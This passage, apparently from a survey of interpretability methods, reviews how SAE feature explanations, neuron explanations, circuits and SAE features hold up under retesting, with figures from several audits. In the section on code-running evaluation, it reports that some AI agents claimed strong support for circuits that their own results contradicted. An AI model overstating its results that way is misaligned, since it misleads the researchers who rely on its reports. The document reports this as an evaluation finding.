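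Ablating features as a group can reveal effects that single ablations miss. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing any one of eight selected SAE features in an aircraft image classifier never changed the predicted class. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that ablating nine features together cut a language model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. This is strong evidence that the group matters, but it does not show that each feature in it does.

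### What a causal claim must specify

Whether a feature "affects the model's answers" can depend on how researchers define the intervention and the effect. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched two Gemma 3 models for SAE features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They filtered out features that mainly tracked the question's format or topic, then intervened on the remaining 55 using new questions. They measured the effect on the margin between the model's scores for the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer.

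When Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed the selected features on the tokens of the question or the answer options, the margin moved by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active features. On the last token of the prompt, the selected features had less effect than random ones, 0.154 against 0.237. Very few answers changed. Of 41,280 interventions on the question or the options, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. The direction of the effects was also unstable when they changed the prompt format or the order of the answers.

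A researcher could describe these results as a success or a failure by choosing the outcome afterwards. A causal claim should therefore specify four things before testing:

- *The intervention*: the layer, the tokens, the replacement value and, for steering, the strength.
- *The outcome*: for instance, the probability that the next word is "sorry", or whether the whole reply contains an apology.
- *The comparison inputs*: the prompts on which the effect should appear, those on which it should not, and the control feature that receives the same treatment.
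- *The minimum effect*: the smallest change that would matter for the claim.

A complete claim about feature 4217 might be that setting it to zero on every token of a complaint email lowers the probability of an apology in the reply. The drop, averaged over new complaint emails, would have to be at least ten percentage points larger than the drop from zeroing a random feature with similar activity. The null hypothesis is that the difference between the two drops is less than ten points. The researcher can test it on a fixed number of emails, or with an e-process, as Khera did for GPT-2 small. Trying three replacement values and five outcomes would produce 15 claims, all of which belong in the same family for any correction.

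If the test does not reject the null hypothesis, the researcher should report the range of effects consistent with the data and whether any near-copies of the feature remained active. Otherwise, "no effect" could mean that feature 4217 does nothing, that there were too few emails to detect its effect, or that the feature for "we regret" produced the same effect in its place.

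## How often published explanations survive retesting

Suppose a public catalogue explains feature 4217 as "expressions of apology" and gives the explanation a high score. A second team that wants to check this could do four different things, all of which people call replication:

- *Rerun the code.* The team runs the original program on the original data and checks that it gets the same score. A flaw in the test, such as marks that give away the answers, will reproduce perfectly.
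- *Rescore on new data.* The team keeps the explanation and the method of scoring but draws new passages. This exposes scores that were high by luck. In the ETH Zürich study, scores changed greatly from one draw of passages to another.
- *Apply a stricter test.* The team uses letters of condolence as negatives, or ablates the feature. An explanation can fail even if its original score was accurate, and only 45% of the strongly enriched Pythia features passed when researchers ablated them.
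- *Train a new SAE.* The team trains another SAE on the same model from a different random seed and looks for a feature like 4217. If it finds none, the explanation may still be true of the original feature, but the feature looks less like a basic part of the model.

The explanation of feature 4217 could pass any one of these retests and fail the rest, so the success rate for one kind of retest can't be used to estimate the rate for another.

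Nobody appears to have published a replication rate for interpretability as a field. The nearest figure is for machine learning in general. Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without consulting their official code, and counted a paper as replicated if at least 75% of its claims held up. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that 63.5% met this standard. Interpretability has only separate retests, each with its own sample and definition of success.

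### OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues audited the highest-scoring explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had released that year. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 they counted with explanations that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. OpenAI's announcement had put that number at about 1,000.

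The audit used new sentences and a stricter criterion, which required an explanation to predict every activation of the neuron. To test this, Huang and colleagues used two sets of sentences for each explanation. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and each went into a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fits the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and dropped the wrong and ambiguous ones.

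Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the phrases that fit an explanation did not activate the neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the activating phrases did not fit the explanation. The average F1 score was 0.56. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

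As a baseline, Huang and colleagues tested the same explanations on randomly chosen neurons and got an average F1 of 0.00. The explanations therefore contain a good deal of information about the neurons they were written for, even if they are unreliable as literal descriptions. A linear probe trained on 16 neurons with similar explanations raised F1 to 0.73, but a probe trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their explanations added only 0.04.

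The audit was harsh because it counted any activation above zero, no matter how faint. It also gave every phrase on GPT-3.5's list equal weight, even if the phrase is rare in ordinary text. OpenAI's scores mostly concerned each neuron's strongest activations, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a reader who sees the explanation "days of the week" will expect the neuron to activate on every day, including Thursday.

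Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores were not better. The correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, although all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak.

### Why ten excerpts miss a rare error

Huang and colleagues also describe how an explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect simulation score. If a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001", half of what the explanation predicts is false, so its precision is 0.50.

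As with other explanations that are too broad, only the five random excerpts among the ten in OpenAI's test are likely to reveal the mistake. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of including such an excerpt. The faulty explanation would therefore get a perfect score 99.5% of the time, and the test would detect about five errors in 1,000 neurons with this kind of mistake. A researcher would need roughly 3,000 random excerpts for a 95% chance of including "2001" at least once.

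Huang and colleagues avoid this by sampling phrases that fit the explanation instead of sampling from the corpus. For the explanation "years 2000 and 2001", about half the phrases should contain "2001", so 20 phrases are more than enough.

### Swapping neurons' activations

The audit also used patching to test whether the explained neurons affect the model's output. For example, a researcher can run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace a neuron's activation with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001.

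Huang and colleagues chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. They devised two tasks per concept, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They then swapped the activations of a growing share of neurons, selected at random, by the score of the relevant explanation, or by how well the neuron's activation tracked the concept in the test inputs.

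Neurons chosen by explanation score had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks. Number neurons chosen this way had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by activation. Swapping all the neurons in the relevant layers did change the answers, so the swapping method did not cause the poor result. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect.

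Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron controlled the answer. The neurons may still have a causal role, since others may carry the same information. But someone who used these explanations to decide which weights to edit would have done about as well by picking neurons at random.

### Audits of SAE explanations

A manual audit suggests that many features in a large SAE have no simple description, even though SAE features were expected to be easier to explain than neurons and score higher on average. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features from a Gemma 3 27B SAE with 262,000 features, along with Neuronpedia's explanations of them.

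For 155 of the 200 in the sample, the top-activating passages had no coherent pattern. The explanation was accurate for 23 of the other 45. So 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate explanation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 17%.

Most of the explanations that failed were for features with no visible pattern to describe, so even a perfect explainer could have reached only 22.5%. Where there was a pattern, the explanations were right about half the time. The audit relied on top-activating passages, which made it lenient in one respect, because such passages rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. It also covered only one layer of one model. Meng and colleagues found that usable explanations were more common among features with low index numbers, which this SAE's training method favours, so a catalogue's quality can vary even within one SAE.

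They then used a language model to check that the passages shared a pattern and that the explanation was specific and matched them. Fifty randomly chosen pairs that passed this filter looked generally sound. A user who needs a few thousand good explanations may therefore do better to discard most of a catalogue than to rely on its average quality.

*SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia explained as web development instructions. Passages written from that explanation did not activate the feature at all, and it responds instead to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own explainer, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

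Explanations of abstract features need a further check. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) requires a reasoning feature to respond much more to text involving reasoning, and to keep responding when someone paraphrases the text without changing the argument. A feature that only detects the word "wait" could meet the first requirement. Steering it could also make the model write "wait" more often, which might be mistaken for evidence that the feature plays a causal role in reasoning.

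Steering results have also proved fragile. Ronge and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic-style feature steering on Llama 3.1. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), they found that the effects depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a feature will have the same effect in other settings.

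### Six published circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe performs a particular task. It consists of attention heads and other components, together with the connections, or edges, between them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied formal tests to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning that researchers had built a network to contain a known circuit. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models:

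- *Induction* continues a repeated sequence, so that "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" leads to "ley".
- *Indirect object identification* (IOI) completes a sentence with the right one of two names.
- *Greater-than* completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- *Docstring* predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Shi and colleagues designed three strict tests. The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on each input and checks whether each outperforms the other about half the time, within ten percentage points. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges by comparing the effect of removing each edge with the effect of removing an edge from an added random path. It applies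 a Bonferroni correction because it tests many edges.

They also used an easier test of necessity, which checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. They drew the random circuit either from outside the original circuit or from the whole model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Necessity, against the rest of the model | Necessity, against the whole model |
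|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, proportion of a token | pass | pass | pass | – | – |
| Synthetic, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass | – | – |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

None of the four discovered circuits passed all three strict tests, but Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits are far from random. The IOI and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

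The equivalence test is strict because it measures only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each input, not by how much. A circuit that scores very slightly below the model on every input will fail. The minimality results are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

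A pass on a strict test is weaker evidence than a pass on the necessity test. The null hypothesis in all three strict tests is that the circuit is flawless, so a circuit passes when the researchers fail to find a flaw. Too little data would make passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real flaws.

Another way to retest a circuit is to try to rediscover it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six discovery algorithms on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, which already had a published circuit. Three recovered 60–67% of the published heads, and the others recovered 33%, 13% and none. Yet the circuit with none of the published heads received a perfect score for reproducing the model's behaviour when the researchers ablated everything outside it. Circuits other than the published one can therefore perform well. The comparison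 used one random seed and 256 evaluation examples, so the exact percentages may not be stable.

Repeating one algorithm can also produce different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports pairs of circuits that gave equivalent outputs but shared only 37% of their combined edges. It recommends doing at least three separate runs and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. The level of detail also affects how much circuits overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components overlapped even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks.

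### Training the SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features reappear when only the random seed changes. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in another so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

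By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

These rates depend on the SAE as well as the language model. Larger SAEs shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features recur in GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs and an older, more stable design.

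Features found in more of the SAEs had higher detection scores on average, but some that did not recur also had excellent explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a vague explanation about short groups of characters, which scored 0.56. A missing counterpart is therefore no reason to reject an explanation, though it does undermine the idea that an SAE lists all the features a model uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations.

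The subspace that several features span may be more stable than any single feature, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* concludes in its title. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for apologies, while another splits the same activations between a feature for "sorry" and a feature for "we regret". The two SAEs would contain much the same information but produce different catalogues.

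Two features can also point in the same direction but activate on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a November 2026 study, therefore compares what the features do. It ablates a feature, separately ablates its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compares the two changes in the model's output. A pair passes if

‖change from the match − change from the original‖² / ‖change from the original‖² ≤ 0.25

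with both sums taken over the same set of new images. This means that the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the original change. The models were vision encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers, so the rates may not apply to language models. Each setting had five SAEs and 2,560 matched pairs.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs with similar directions | Pairs with similar effects | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
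|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 58% |

"Similar directions" here means a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. Counting features by direction alone would overstate how many have the same effect, most of all at layer 6 of DINOv2, where 208 of the 512 pairs with similar directions failed. The choice of 0.25 as the limit affects the rates only moderately. At that layer, 7.5% of pairs would pass with a limit of 0.1 and 16.3% with a limit of 0.5.

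The passes are not due to chance. No pair passed when the second SAE's directions stayed random, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when the author shuffled the matches among trained features. Feature splitting also does not explain most of the failures. When the author replaced a poorly matched feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, at most 11 such pairs passed in each setting.

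The study was also meant to test whether features that pass keep the same name in the other SAE, but the object labels on its images covered too few features. It is therefore still unknown how often a feature's explanation carries over when its effect does.

### Checking research by running its code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that evaluates interpretability projects by running their code, and applied it to 30 projects. Ten were replications of published work by AI agents, ten were AI agents' projects on open questions, and ten were the public code of papers by human researchers. For each project, the evaluator filled in a checklist on whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code runs, whether a fresh attempt gives the same numbers, and whether the findings extend to new models or data. A project passed an item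 only if it passed in all three of the evaluator's runs.

On average, the human projects passed 78.9% of the items that applied to them. The agents' projects passed 75.0% when repeating published work and 75.7% on open questions. The comparison is slightly biased towards the agents, because their checklist included extra items on following instructions, and the agents repeating published work did relatively well on those items.

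The two groups differed most in how they reported uncertainty. Six of the ten human projects gave adequate error bars or significance tests, while none of the 20 agent projects did. Some agents also drew conclusions that their own results contradicted. One reported strong support for its IOI circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's performance, so it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Another claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation.

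The human projects had different problems. The code for a paper on erasing concepts from language models lacked scripts for two of the reported experiments, and the code for a paper on how models track beliefs contained a notebook that would not open. Only human projects failed to generalise to new models or data, partly because their code was often written for one type of model.

Bai and colleagues also report that over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure. This is less alarming than it sounds, because reproducibility covers 11 items, including whether the code repeats itself unnecessarily. A project with an independent 80% chance of passing each item would fail at least one about 91% of the time. In the agents' projects, the failures were often crashes that the agent fixed in later code.

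The evaluator agreed with human experts on over 80% of items. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and another 51 they had missed. But only one expert reviewed each project, all three experts had co-written the paper, and they agreed with the evaluator on unnecessary repetition only 30–40% of the time. Ten human projects are also too few to estimate a rate for the field, and none of them was a catalogue of automated explanations.

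In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems a harder task. The systems received only the central claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and had to design and run their own tests. Human experts scored the best system at 87% for use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 86% for analysis.

These percentages are grades for the attempts, not the share of claims that held up. The experts gave credit if the conclusion agreed with the original paper, or if it differed and the system offered a plausible reason, so a careful experiment that contradicted a paper could score highly. A low grade may reflect problems with the system rather than the claim, since many runs by one of the weaker systems ended early because of missing software or unusual file layouts.

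### The rates side by side

| Source | Claim retested | Sample | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | A machine learning paper's results | 255 papers, not specific to interpretability | At least 75% of claims hold in new code | 63.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | The explanation predicts when a neuron activates | 300 top-scoring GPT-2 XL explanations | Average F1 on new sentences | 0.56 |
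| Meng and colleagues | The explanation describes an SAE feature | 200 random Gemma 3 27B features | Coherent pattern and accurate explanation, judged by hand | 11.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | The circuit performs the task | 4 discovered circuits | Passes all three strict tests | 0 of 4 |
| Paulo and Belrose | The feature recurs in a new SAE | SAEs for Llama 3 8B and Pythia-160M | Same partner, cosine of at least 0.7 | 30% and 42% |
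| *Carrying Feature Ablations* | The feature's effect recurs in a new SAE | 2,560 pairs in each of three vision settings | Output error of at most 0.25 | 12%, 41% and 70% |
| Bai and colleagues | The project is coherent, reproducible and general | 20 projects by AI agents | Share of checklist items passed | 75.0% and 75.7% |
| Bai and colleagues | The project is coherent, reproducible and general | 10 projects by human researchers | Share of checklist items passed | 78.9% |

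If 11.5% of a catalogue's explanations are accurate and 30% of its features recur in a new SAE, the share of entries with both properties could be anywhere from zero to 11.5%. Multiplying the rates gives about 3%, but that is correct only if accuracy and recurrence are unrelated. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that they are related, because features that recur more often have better explanations. Measuring the actual share would require auditing the explanations and retraining the SAE on the same model.
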